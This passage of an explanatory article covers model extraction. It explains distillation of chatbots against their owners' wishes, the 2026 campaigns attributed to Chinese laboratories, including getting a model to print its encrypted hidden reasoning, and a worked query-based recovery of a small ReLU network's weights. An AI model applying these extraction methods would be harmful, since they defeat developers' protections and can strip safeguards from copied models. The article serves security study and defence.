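# When an attacker needs a model's exact parameters and when a copy of its behavior is enough

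## Parameters, behavior and the degrees of copying between them

A neural network is a program that uses many steps of simple arithmetic to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. The numbers that determine this arithmetic are the network's parameters, also called weights. Training starts with random parameters and adjusts them gradually until the outputs suit the task. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have billions of parameters. The companies that train the strongest models mostly keep the parameters on their own servers, so customers send and receive text without seeing them.

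An attacker can copy a model by obtaining its parameters, which gives them the model itself, or copy its behavior by building a second model that gives much the same outputs for the same inputs. Researchers call the second approach model extraction when the builder works from queries to the original. The second model may be a quite different network internally, but for some purposes that difference doesn't matter.

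### Inside a very small network

The vocabulary is easiest to learn on a network with a single hidden unit, the basic building block between input and output. This one takes a number x, multiplies it by an input weight of 3, adds a bias of −6, and replaces the result with zero if it is negative. (That last step is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a common choice in practice.) An output weight of 2 then multiplies what is left:

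output = 2 × max(0, 3x − 6)

For x = 5 the unit computes 3 × 5 − 6 = 9, and the output is 18. For x = 1 the sum is negative and the output is 0.

The parameters are 3, −6 and 2, which stay the same for every input. The 9 is an activation, an intermediate value that exists only while the network processes a particular input. The last layer of a classifier or language model produces a raw score for each possible label or next word. A fixed formula then turns these scores, called logits, into probabilities.

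A gradient is a list of slopes, each measuring how fast the output changes as one number increases slightly. At x = 5 the output rises 6 times as fast as the input, so the gradient with respect to the input is 6. The gradient with respect to the parameters is 10 for the input weight, 2 for the bias and 9 for the output weight. Training uses parameter gradients to move each parameter a small step in the direction that reduces the error. Input gradients show which small change to an input would shift the output most.

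The access an owner gives determines how much of this an outsider can see. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines black-box access as the ability to design inputs, send them and analyze the outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the activations, the gradients and the ability to fine-tune the model (train it further on a smaller dataset). *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) places logits and fine-tuning on the user's own data in a middle "grey-box" tier.

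Researchers who study extraction usually treat logits as a kind of output. This classification is more useful for questions about copying, because a caller can get logits by sending an input, without access to the model's internals. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, list five things a service might return for a query: the top label alone, the top label with its score, the few highest-scoring labels with their scores, the scores for all labels, or the raw logits. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, note that raw logits leak the most and the top label alone leaks the least. Two services can therefore both be "black-box" and leak very different amounts.

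### From a similar score to the same file

The loosest kind of copy matches the original's task accuracy, meaning it gets about as many answers right. Accuracy is measured against the correct answers, so a copy that corrects the original's mistakes is better. Fidelity is the share of inputs on which the copy and the original give the same output, mistakes included.

A copy can match a model's accuracy without matching its individual predictions. Suppose a model sorts 100 emails into spam and not spam and gets 90 right. A copy that also gets 90 right, but errs on ten different emails, agrees with the original on only 80.

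Jagielski and colleagues presented this distinction between accuracy and fidelity at the USENIX Security conference in 2020 and tied each measure to a motive. A thief wants accuracy, in order to stop paying for the service or to sell a competing one. An attacker on reconnaissance is preparing a further attack on the original, perhaps to find inputs that fool it or to learn whether a certain person's record was in its training data. That attacker wants fidelity, because the original's peculiarities are the target. Jagielski and Papernot's *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020) illustrates this with a line that separates crosses from dots but leaves four of these marks on the wrong side. One copy of the line fixes all four errors, which suits the thief, and another repeats them, which suits the attacker on reconnaissance.

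Language models show the same split between accuracy and similarity to the original. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests six extraction methods with 1,000 queries each, using a 70-billion-parameter Llama model as the original and an 8-billion-parameter one as the copy. The copy made by one method, Model Leeching, averaged 61.05% accuracy on six tests, against 61.12% for the best method, but it scored 0.073 on similarity to the original's text, where the highest score was 0.349. Liu and colleagues attribute the low similarity to the training data, because Model Leeching keeps only the answer from each response and discards the rest of the wording.

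The similarity score measures how close the texts are, which is a looser standard than identical output. The smaller Llama was also a capable model before the extraction, so not all of its accuracy was copied.

Fidelity also depends on the test inputs. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small image classifier while giving the hypothetical attacker every advantage, even the same random starting values and order of training examples as the original. The only remaining differences came from tiny irregularities in the graphics hardware's arithmetic. The copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of ordinary test images, but on only 73.6% of images altered to mislead the classifier and 65.7% of random noise images. A fidelity figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the test inputs are known, and an attacker who plans to use unusual inputs should discount a figure measured on ordinary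 ones.

Functional equivalence requires the same output on every possible input, including noise that no customer would ever send, which is a far stronger demand than high fidelity on a test set. Jagielski and colleagues describe a family of small networks that return zero almost everywhere. If each input value has 256 possible levels, as image pixels do, one of these networks only twelve units wide can be nonzero on at most one input in about 4.3 billion. A copy that always returned zero would pass nearly any random test without reproducing any of the network's nonzero outputs.

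Jagielski and colleagues also prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even given the weights of both, so no known method is fast in every case. Researchers therefore work with an approximate version. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020) define two models as (ε, δ)-functionally equivalent on a set of inputs if their outputs differ by at most ε on all but a fraction δ of the set. They estimated ε for a δ of one in a billion by running a billion inputs through both models.

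A functionally equivalent copy can compute its outputs differently from the original. For example, it could be a larger network with some idle units. In exact recovery, the attacker obtains the original's parameters, apart from small numerical errors and changes that don't affect any output. The strictest degree of copying is an identical file, with the same numbers in the same order. Jagielski and colleagues reserve "exact extraction" for identical weights and call it a strawman, because no amount of input and output data could uniquely identify those weights.

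### Many sets of numbers, one function

The small network from earlier shows why. Divide its input weight and bias by three, and multiply its output weight by three. The parameters go from 3, −6 and 2 to 1, −2 and 6:

output = 6 × max(0, x − 2)

For x = 5 this gives 6 × 3 = 18, as before, and for x = 1 it gives 0. The two formulas agree for every x because a positive factor can move in or out of the max without changing the result. Any positive factor works in place of three, so there are infinitely many such triples, and an attacker cannot distinguish them by querying the model. A weight symmetry is a change to the parameters that leaves the output the same on every input.

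ReLU and similar functions have this symmetry. The survey *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) shows that units built on tanh, an S-shaped function, allow the signs of their incoming and outgoing weights to be flipped together, but don't allow this rescaling.

The order of the hidden units is also arbitrary. The next layer sums their contributions, so shuffling the units doesn't change the result as long as each keeps its own incoming and outgoing weights. A layer of 32 units has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ orderings, all of which compute the same thing. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives both rules, reordering and positive scaling, in a few lines of algebra.

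Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, have a symmetry of their own. In the attention step, two parameter matrices, W_Q and W_K, produce a query vector and a key vector for each word. The dot product of one word's query with another word's key is a score that governs how much the first word draws on the second. If the query is (2, 1) and the key is (3, 4), the score is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K doubles the query and halves the key, so the score is still 4 × 1.5 + 2 × 2 = 10.

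The general rule allows much more than doubling. Scores depend on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ. *On a group of invariances in a class of functions* (2026) gives a short proof that, for any invertible matrix P, replacing W_Q with W_Q P and W_K with W_K P⁻ᵀ (the inverse transpose of P) leaves this product unchanged, because P and its inverse cancel. One can make a similar paired change to the matrices that carry an attention head's result onward, and one can also reorder whole heads. Many language models mark word positions by rotating queries and keys, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) points out that such schemes can rule out some choices of P. Multiplying a head's queries by a nonzero constant and dividing its keys by the same constant still leaves the scores unchanged.

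Scaling and reordering are the only symmetries of ReLU networks with one hidden layer, outside some degenerate cases. For deeper networks, *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) reports that no general description was known. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) studies the additional symmetries that can occur. The simplest example is a unit with input weight 0. It always outputs zero whether its bias is 0 or −1, but no rescaling turns one bias into the other.

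Before comparing recovered weights with the true ones, Carlini and colleagues match the units and undo the scaling. For some networks this failed, even though the outputs agreed to within 2⁻⁴⁵ on all but a billionth of inputs. They suspected that the two sets of weights were equivalent in further ways that their matching did not cover.

So "exact" parameters can only mean parameters that are exact up to symmetry. An attacker who wants to run the model can use any member of the equivalent set, since all members compute the same function by definition. Any member also gives the same input gradients, because these depend only on the function. For example, at x = 5 both versions of the small network have an input gradient of 6.

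Parameter gradients, however, differ between the two versions. They are 10, 2 and 9 in the version with parameters 3, −6 and 2, and 30, 6 and 3 in the version with 1, −2 and 6. One training step to raise the output, with a step size of 0.01, takes the original network's output from 18 to about 19.9 and the rescaled network's from 18 to about 27.5. The two networks therefore no longer compute the same function.

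*Same Function, Different Gradients* (Kim, 2026) shows that, at realistic scale, two models with the same behavior but different parameters can respond differently to the same pruning method. Kim rescaled queries against keys in a text classifier, which left every prediction unchanged, and then used gradient size to choose 22 attention heads to remove from each version. The two selections differed in four heads. After the removal, one version classified 94.84% of a validation set correctly and the other 50.92%, which is about what random guessing would achieve.

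This qualifies the claim without overturning it. Anyone who holds one member of the set can compute the others, and when Kim first rebalanced the paired matrices to a standard scale, both versions led to identical decisions in every test. The owner's own scaling isn't a standard to match, since the paired matrices were already somewhat out of balance in all eight public models that Kim checked. An attacker with a badly scaled copy can rebalance it with a little work and needs nothing more from the owner. Apart from saving that work, the identical file is better only because it fits directly with anything that refers to the original's layout, such as notes on what a certain numbered unit responds to.

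### The test: outputs or parameters

A copy of a model's behavior is enough for an attack that uses only outputs, provided the copy is faithful enough on the inputs that matter. Other attacks must read the parameters, compute gradients through them or change them. These require access to parameters, though not necessarily the original model's. An attacker can train a substitute model on the original's outputs, then read and change the substitute's parameters at will. Jagielski and colleagues describe extraction this way, as a means for someone with black-box access to mount white-box attacks on the copy. How well the results carry over to the original has to be tested experimentally.

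This test applies to four uses an attacker may have for a model. The first is running a rival service. The second is further training, to add an ability or remove a safeguard. The third is gradient attacks, which compute inputs that make a model misbehave. The fourth is studying the internals, to look for the mechanisms behind the model's outputs or for traces of its training data.

The test depends on what the procedure needs, regardless of who holds the file. Some developers offer fine-tuning as a service, in which the customer uploads data, the developer's computers change the parameters, and the customer sees only the changed model's outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* uses the term "de facto white-box" access for the most permissive form of this arrangement, where a user can run any process on the model but cannot copy its parameters. An attacker whose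 procedure has to change the parameters may therefore succeed without ever obtaining a copy of them.

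## Copying behavior by training on a model's outputs

The cheapest way to copy a model's behavior is to query it and train a second model on its answers. This is called distillation, and the original model is the "teacher" and the copy the "student". Distillation began as a way for owners to shrink their own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) wanted to replace very large networks with ones small enough to serve many users. They suspected that the idea had been neglected because people equated a network's knowledge with its parameter values, which made it hard to see how a different network could keep the same knowledge. They preferred to think of the knowledge as the mapping from inputs to outputs. A student can learn that mapping with a different number of parameters and without access to the teacher's parameters.

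### From prompts to a student

The copier first needs prompts, because the student model learns only from the behavior they bring out. For a narrow skill, a handful of examples can be enough to start from. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, took ten factual questions with answers and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar ones. For a broad copy, they didn't need to query the model, because users had already posted many ChatGPT conversations online. They gathered about 50,000 from one sharing site, plus more from public chat servers and a research collection.

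Next the copier sends the prompts, stores the outputs and trains the student on them. Copiers of language models usually start from an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, so the student can already write and reason to some degree. For each stored prompt, the training program measures how much the student's output differs from the teacher's and adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the difference. Training requires gradients only from the student, so black-box access to the teacher is enough. In a poster for the hacker conference DEF CON, AI Village divides the work into five steps (select, seed, steer, generate, train).

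The number of queries needed to copy a model's behavior depends on what data the attacker already has. In one experiment, Jagielski and colleagues copied a classifier of house-number photographs that had been trained on 73,257 labeled images and scored 97.36%. They gave the attacker the same images without the labels, and a training method that also learns from unlabeled data. With 250 queries, the copy scored 95.82%. A copy trained only on the queried images needed 4,000 queries to reach 94.25%. Few attackers will have the original training images, but many can find similar ones.

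### Matching probabilities and matching text

The loss measures how far the student's outputs are from the teacher's, and its form depends on what the teacher returns. Hinton and colleagues use a photograph of a BMW to illustrate the most informative case, in which the teacher returns a probability for every class. A good classifier gives "car" nearly all the probability, but it also gives "garbage truck" far more than "carrot", and that ratio gives information about how the classifier generalizes.

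Suppose the teacher's logits are 6 for car, 2 for garbage truck and −2 for carrot. The formula that turns logits into probabilities is

pᵢ = exp(vᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ / T)

where vᵢ is the logit for label i and T is a setting called the temperature, normally 1. At T = 1 the probabilities are 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.03%. At T = 4 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The order stays the same, but the small probabilities are now large enough to affect training.

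The usual measure of distance between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The divergence is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Suppose a student has two logits swapped, with −2 for garbage truck and 2 for carrot. At T = 1 the divergence is only 0.07, so training barely corrects the mistake. At T = 4 it is 0.155. Raising the temperature also shrinks the gradients by a factor of about T², so Hinton and colleagues multiply the loss by T² to compensate, which raises the 0.155 to about 2.5. The swap then counts 35 times as much as it did at T = 1. If the teacher had returned only the label "car", this student would have the same loss as a perfect copy, and training would never fix the error.

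If the copier also knows the correct labels, a second term helps:

loss = T² × KL(p‖q) − λ log q(correct label)

The first term uses temperature T for both models, the second uses temperature 1, and λ is a small weight. At very high temperatures, the first term becomes proportional to the squared difference between the two models' logits, after each model's logits are shifted to average zero.

Soft probabilities can carry a lot of information. On handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 test errors. A smaller network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, but 74 when it also learned to match the large network's probabilities at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training images. It still recognized 98.6% of the 3s in the test set after they corrected one bias, which they tuned on that same test set. It had learned what a 3 looks like from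 the small probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on images of other digits. An owner who withholds answers on one topic can therefore still leak information about that topic if the interface returns full probabilities.

Most chatbots return only text. A language model writes one token at a time (a word or part of a word), drawing each from a probability distribution over its whole vocabulary. The student's loss on a stored answer is

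loss = −Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and yₜ is the teacher's t-th token. A student that gave the teacher's next token a probability of 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss, and one that gave it 0.9 adds 0.11. This is the ordinary loss for training a language model, with the teacher's writing in place of human writing.

As the number of samples grows, the average of this loss approaches the KL divergence at T = 1 plus a constant that the student can't affect. Enough sampled text therefore contains the same information as the probabilities, but each sample provides much less of it. If the BMW classifier drew its label at random from its probabilities, "garbage truck" would turn up about once in 56 draws and "carrot" about once in 3,000, while seeing the probabilities once would give both numbers.

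### What each kind of output adds

Returning only a model's highest probabilities instead of the full list doesn't necessarily make a copy less accurate. Jagielski and colleagues used about 130,000 public images to query an image classifier trained on a billion Instagram photographs. A model trained on the public images' original labels had the right answer among its top five guesses 83.5% of the time. Training on the classifier's scores for all 1,000 labels raised this to 84.8%, and training on only its five highest scores raised it to 85.0%.

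For language models the equivalent is the log-probability of each possible next token. In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained students of several sizes, each to match the full distribution of a teacher one size larger. They used the divergence in the other direction, KL(q‖p), which is large when the student favors tokens to which the teacher assigns very low probability. A student with 0.6 billion parameters gained 4.3 percentage points on competition mathematics and 3.7 on programming. With 4 billion parameters the gains were 0 and 1.8 points, and an 8-billion-parameter student got slightly worse at mathematics. A much stronger teacher might still help a large student, but on this evidence hiding log-probabilities mostly inconveniences copiers with small models.

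An attacker can also use the teacher model to grade the student model's answers. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. If the teacher scores the student's attempts against a rubric, the student learns the teacher's judgment without imitating its prose.

The most valuable output is probably the reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that many current models write before their final answer. The final answer to a hard problem may be a single number, while the trace shows the intermediate steps, dead ends and checks. Li and colleagues found that traces help some student models more than others. They gave students the first quarter, half or three quarters of a correct solution to finish. The 0.6-billion-parameter student succeeded 71% of the time and the 4-billion-parameter student 92%.

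OpenAI shows customers a summary of its models' reasoning but hides the trace itself. OpenAI's post *Combatting adversarial distillation* (November 20, 2026) reports an experiment on how much protection this gives. An Astra-class teacher model worked through programming and defensive cybersecurity tasks. OpenAI then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the exact traces and the other on the summaries, added a short round of reinforcement learning, and tested both on security benchmarks. The scores below are percentages for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 tokens, as reported in 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026).

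| Test and stage | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on exact traces |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9 | 20.3 |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2 | 36.0 |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 13.3 |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6 | 38.4 |

Students trained on traces scored higher than those trained on summaries in all four comparisons. With a budget of about 16,000 tokens, however, the student trained on summaries did better on ExploitBench after reinforcement learning, scoring 18.0% against 13.6% for the one trained on traces. This may be because a student trained on long traces learns to reason at length and runs out of tokens, but this is a guess.

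OpenAI concludes that protecting traces limits the transfer of ability, and says it is still testing other students and training recipes. The company has a commercial reason to like this result, but its own figures suggest that the protection is partial. After reinforcement learning, the student that saw only summaries reached 73% of the other student's score on one test and 80% on the other. Hiding traces makes a copy worse, at least when the copy can think for a long time, but it still leaves a copier with a lot of useful training data.

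### The campaigns of 2026

Companies routinely distill their own models. The dispute is over distilling a model against its owner's wishes, which American developers call adversarial distillation. *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models*, by Wildeford and Bearman, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published evidence of it in February 2026.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) has the most detailed counts of such copying. The company attributes over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: MiniMax (more than 13 million), Moonshot AI (more than 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (more than 150,000). Anthropic doesn't sell access in China, so the laboratories went through resellers. One reseller ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at a time and mixed the copying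 requests with ordinary customers' traffic.

All three laboratories concentrated their requests on the skills that set Claude apart, such as coding and using software tools. DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against rubrics and write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished response. Moonshot later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. Anthropic says it attributed the requests to the laboratories with high confidence, based on network addresses, account metadata and, in some cases, corroboration by other companies, but it has not released the underlying records.

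In September 2026, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, added Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI to the list. The agencies say the six companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

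Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1. DeepSeek could have trained later V3 releases on their outputs, but not the original R1. This is a reason to treat the claims about specific models with some care, though it doesn't refute the general charge.

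OpenAI's report of the same month, *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, covers the extraction of hidden reasoning. OpenAI's systems return reasoning to the customer in encrypted form so that a conversation can continue later. According to the report, the operators moved encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in readable text, without breaking the encryption or getting into a database. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports low-level activity from July 1, then 16,000 prompts from 4,000 users on July 24 and 25. By July 28, when OpenAI shut the operation down and fixed the flaw, there were 15,000 suspicious users. The 16,000 prompts were attempts, and the number that succeeded is not public. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot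 but, as Johnson points out, offered no technical evidence.

OpenAI takes action against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week over distillation, and the pace rose sharply over the summer, according to webindia123's *OpenAI strengthens safeguards against AI model distillation* (2026). None of these distillation campaigns required the target models' parameters.

### How close the copies come

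In 2023, training on a model's outputs did not seem to copy its abilities very well. Gudibande and colleagues trained models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversation. Crowd workers rated about 70% of the best copy's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, coding and problem solving, the copies trained to imitate ChatGPT broadly did no better than the models they started from, and adding more imitation data didn't help. The copies had picked up ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style. For example, one of them produced a neat bulleted list that was wrong throughout when asked about a reinforcement learning method.

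Two other results from that paper have held up better than the claim in its title. Students trained on the 6,000 narrow factual questions improved a great deal and approached ChatGPT's accuracy on that kind of question. Starting from a stronger base model also helped far more than adding imitation data. Today's copiers have much stronger base models, and the campaigns that Anthropic described were similarly narrow, aiming huge numbers of prompts at a few skills. The campaigns were also much larger. If their 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens, which is only a guess, they would contain over a hundred times as many tokens as the paper's largest dataset. The 2023 failure is therefore weak evidence of what a well-funded laboratory can do now.

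A copy with similar scores is still far from functionally equivalent, and Jagielski and colleagues give several reasons why training on outputs is unlikely ever to achieve equivalence. One is that no realistic set of queries would find the rare nonzero outputs of a network like their example, which almost always outputs zero. Another is randomness in the starting parameters and the order of the data. If two students trained on identical answers disagree about an input, at least one of those outputs comes from this randomness and not from the teacher.

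The Fashion-MNIST experiment that produced the 93.7% ceiling on agreement also shows that an attacker gains little by controlling the randomness. With different starting values and a different data order, agreement was still 93.4% on ordinary test images, but it fell from 73.6% to 67.1% on images altered to mislead the classifier. The copies diverged most on examples that were not typical of their class, which are the ones an attacker doing reconnaissance cares about.

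Jagielski and colleagues also use a theorem from earlier work about algorithms that learn only from noisy averages over many examples. Gradient descent, the standard way of training networks, is one such algorithm. To learn a deep network with random parameters, these algorithms need a number of examples that grows exponentially with the network's depth. Real networks don't have random parameters, so the theorem doesn't show how hard they are to copy. But it means that anyone who wants perfect fidelity has to assume something about the network's structure or look at individual outputs instead of averages.

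Recent work on language models mostly examines what students lose without any drop in their scores. *How Is Uncertainty Propagated in Knowledge Distillation?* (2026) notes that the gap between accuracy and fidelity appears in these models too. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) argues more generally that training constrains only the kinds of output that the copier collected, on the kinds of prompt that the copier sent. Everything else can drift, including how well the student's confidence tracks its accuracy, when it refuses, how it handles hostile or unusual inputs, and how varied its answers are. Wang's position paper collects other people's evidence. The most striking example is a study of distilled code models, which found behavioral discrepancies of up to 62% between student and teacher that accuracy tests missed, and a drop in performance under attack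 that was up to 285% greater for the students.

A student model trained on a teacher's stored answers learns to continue only from the teacher's partial work. When it runs alone, it has to continue from its own work, including any mistakes, so it drifts into situations that the training data never covered. Errors can build up more over longer tasks. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this could harm a student's calibration, the match between its stated confidence and its actual success. It also reports that hardly anyone has tested whether calibration carries over to small student agents.

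Training on a model's outputs can leave out some of its behavior, and copiers sometimes welcome that. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) trained American open-weight models on financial reasoning from DeepSeek V4 Flash. DeepSeek's model scored 45 points higher for censorship on questions sensitive to the Chinese government than on matched control questions. The students got better at finance, but their censorship stayed at the level of the models they started from. A teacher's safeguards can also fail to transfer, since a student trained only on helpful coding answers sees no examples of refusal.

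### How much of the Chinese laboratories' progress this explains

The accusers differ on the size of the effect, and none of the statements cited here includes a number. The NSA, CISA and FBI call distillation the "critical core" of the six companies' development. Anthropic says the companies' advances depend on it "in significant part". Just Security quotes Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, calling it "part of the reason" for China's rapid progress. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, lists it as one of three ways to close the gap with the United States, along with acquiring more computing power and industrial espionage.

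The best evidence that the outputs matter is how hard the laboratories worked to get them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. The agencies add that DeepSeek's well-known training cost of $5.6 million excludes what the distilled data would have cost to produce.

The accused companies have said much less. DeepSeek gave its fullest answer in September 2025, in the version of its R1 paper published in *Nature*. The company said that R1 had not been trained on reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that its base model had been trained on web pages containing answers from those models. Johnson asked Moonshot to comment on OpenAI's accusation but published no reply.

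The sceptics' main argument is that everyone distills. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* points out that Nvidia's latest Nemotron models are largely distilled from Chinese open-weight models, and that the American institute Ai2 distilled its Olmo models from a mix of open and closed ones. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court whether xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology, Musk began his answer with "Generally AI companies distill". If access to a strong teacher's outputs were enough to reach the frontier, Olmo would have reached it, so the Chinese laboratories must be adding something of their own, such as good base models, computing power and skill at reinforcement learning.

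OpenAI's experiment gives this view some support, although OpenAI ran it to make a different point. On SEC-bench Pro, a short round of reinforcement learning lifted the student trained on summaries from 1.5% to 30.6%. Using the exact traces instead of summaries then added another 7.8 points, so the student's own practice contributed far more than the hidden reasoning did. The two aren't fully separable, because a copier can also use the teacher to write the practice problems and grade the attempts, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did. Studies comparing distillation with reinforcement learning as ways to improve reasoning have also reached conflicting results, according to *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary*.

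A gain after distillation does not always come from the teacher's superior ability. Yu and colleagues found that a model trained on its own outputs reached the same financial-reasoning score as one taught by the more advanced DeepSeek model. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026), a teacher with only 0.7 billion parameters slightly worsened its student's predictions on familiar kinds of text but improved them by 1.6% on unfamiliar ones. Some of the ability that seems to be copied from a teacher may instead come from more training on clean, well-chosen examples.

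The number of exchanges isn't enough to determine how much distillation contributed to the Chinese models. DeepSeek, the most famous of the accused, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges that Anthropic counted, which is hard to reconcile with distillation from Claude being the core of its work. But Anthropic could count only the traffic it detected on its own service, and the agencies list a dozen American models as DeepSeek's sources. A proper estimate would need two training runs from the same base model, one with the American outputs and one without. Only the Chinese laboratories can make that comparison for their own models. Until they do, the evidence supports little more than a substantial contribution to particular skills, of unknown size, and doesn't support the claim that distillation was the "critical core".

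## Solving for a small network's parameters from its answers

Distillation produces a model with new parameters that behaves somewhat like the original. For small networks made of ReLU units, an attacker can calculate the original parameters from queries alone. Carlini and colleagues treated this as a problem in cryptanalysis, the study of how to break ciphers. A cipher is a known procedure with a secret key, which cryptanalysts try to work out by choosing inputs and studying the outputs. A neural network is also a known procedure, and its parameters are the secret. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand chosen inputs, and network designers don't try to do the same, so Carlini and colleagues thought it would be surprising if networks were safe.

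*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chavez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) cites an old result about working from a fixed list of inputs and outputs. Deciding whether any network with just three units fits such a list is NP-complete, so no fast method is known. An attacker who can choose the inputs probably avoids this difficulty.

### Flat pieces and bends

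A ReLU unit is "on" when the sum of its weighted inputs and bias is positive. Otherwise it is "off" and outputs zero. As long as no unit switches, the network only multiplies by fixed numbers and adds, so its output changes linearly with the input. The network's function is therefore piecewise linear, meaning it is made of flat pieces joined at bends. The bends lie at critical points, the inputs where some unit's sum is exactly zero.

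At a critical point one unit's contribution appears or vanishes, while every other unit contributes the same slope on both sides. The change in slope is therefore due to that unit alone. Take a network with two inputs and two hidden units, A and B:

f = max(0, x₁ + 2x₂ − 2) + 3 × max(0, 2x₁ − x₂ + 1)

Unit A is the first term and unit B is inside the second. The gradient of f is (7, −1) where both units are on and (6, −3) where only B is on. The difference, (1, 2), equals A's input weights.

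### Recovering a two-unit network

Suppose the attacker can query f but doesn't know its parameters. To find a bend, they can search along any line, such as x₂ = 0. At x₁ = 0 the output is 3 and rises by 6 for each unit of x₁. At x₁ = 4 it is 29 and rises by 7. The slopes differ, so there is a bend between these points. If there is only one, it lies where the lines 3 + 6x₁ and 1 + 7x₁ cross, at x₁ = 2 with an output of 15. A query at (2, 0) does return 15, so the attacker has found a critical point. Any other value would have meant more than one bend, and the attacker would have searched a shorter stretch.

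The next step is to measure the bend in several directions with a second difference:

f(x + d) + f(x − d) − 2f(x)

This is zero on a flat piece, because the output falls in one direction by as much as it rises in the other. These are the results at the critical point (2, 0), where f is 15.

| Step d | f(x + d) | f(x − d) | Second difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 22 | 9 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 14 | 18 | 2 |
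| (1, 1) | 21 | 12 | 3 |

A step of 1 works here because no other bend is close. Real attacks use tiny steps.

For small enough steps, the second difference equals g × |w · d|, where w is the unit's list of input weights and g depends on how strongly the unit affects the output. The first two rows show that A's weights have sizes in the ratio 1 to 2. If the weights had opposite signs, their contributions would partly cancel and the last row would be 1. It is 3, so the signs match and A's weights point in the direction (1, 2).

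For B, the second differences at the critical point (2, 5) are 6, 3 and 3. The last is 6 − 3 rather than 6 + 3, so the direction is (2, −1), whose components have opposite signs.

A unit's sum is zero at its critical points, which gives the biases directly. For A, 1 × 2 + 2 × 0 + b = 0, so b = −2. For B, 2 × 2 − 1 × 5 + b = 0, so b = 1.

The sign of each unit's sum is still ambiguous. A unit that computes −x₁ − 2x₂ + 2 would switch at the same places as A and produce the same bends, but it would be on where A is off. To tell them apart, the attacker moves from (2, 0) along the direction (1, 2), which changes A's sum but not B's, since 2 × 1 − 1 × 2 = 0. The output is 20 at (3, 2) and 15 at (1, −2), which is also its value at (2, 0). So A is on at (3, 2) and off at (1, −2), and its sum must be x₁ + 2x₂ − 2. The same test determines B's sign. A step of (2, −1) from B's critical point raises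 the output from 10 to 25, and the opposite step leaves it at 10.

Only the output layer is left, and it has no bends. The attacker can now calculate what A and B produce for any input, so the output is a × A + b × B + c with three unknowns. Three earlier queries are enough to solve for them:

- at (2, 0), 5b + c = 15
- at (2, 5), 10a + c = 10
- at (3, 2), 5a + 5b + c = 20

The solution is a = 1, b = 3 and c = 0, which completes the network. Because of the rescaling symmetry described earlier, an attacker who had written B's weights as (6, −3) and its bias as 3 would have found an output weight of 1 instead.

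### Several layers

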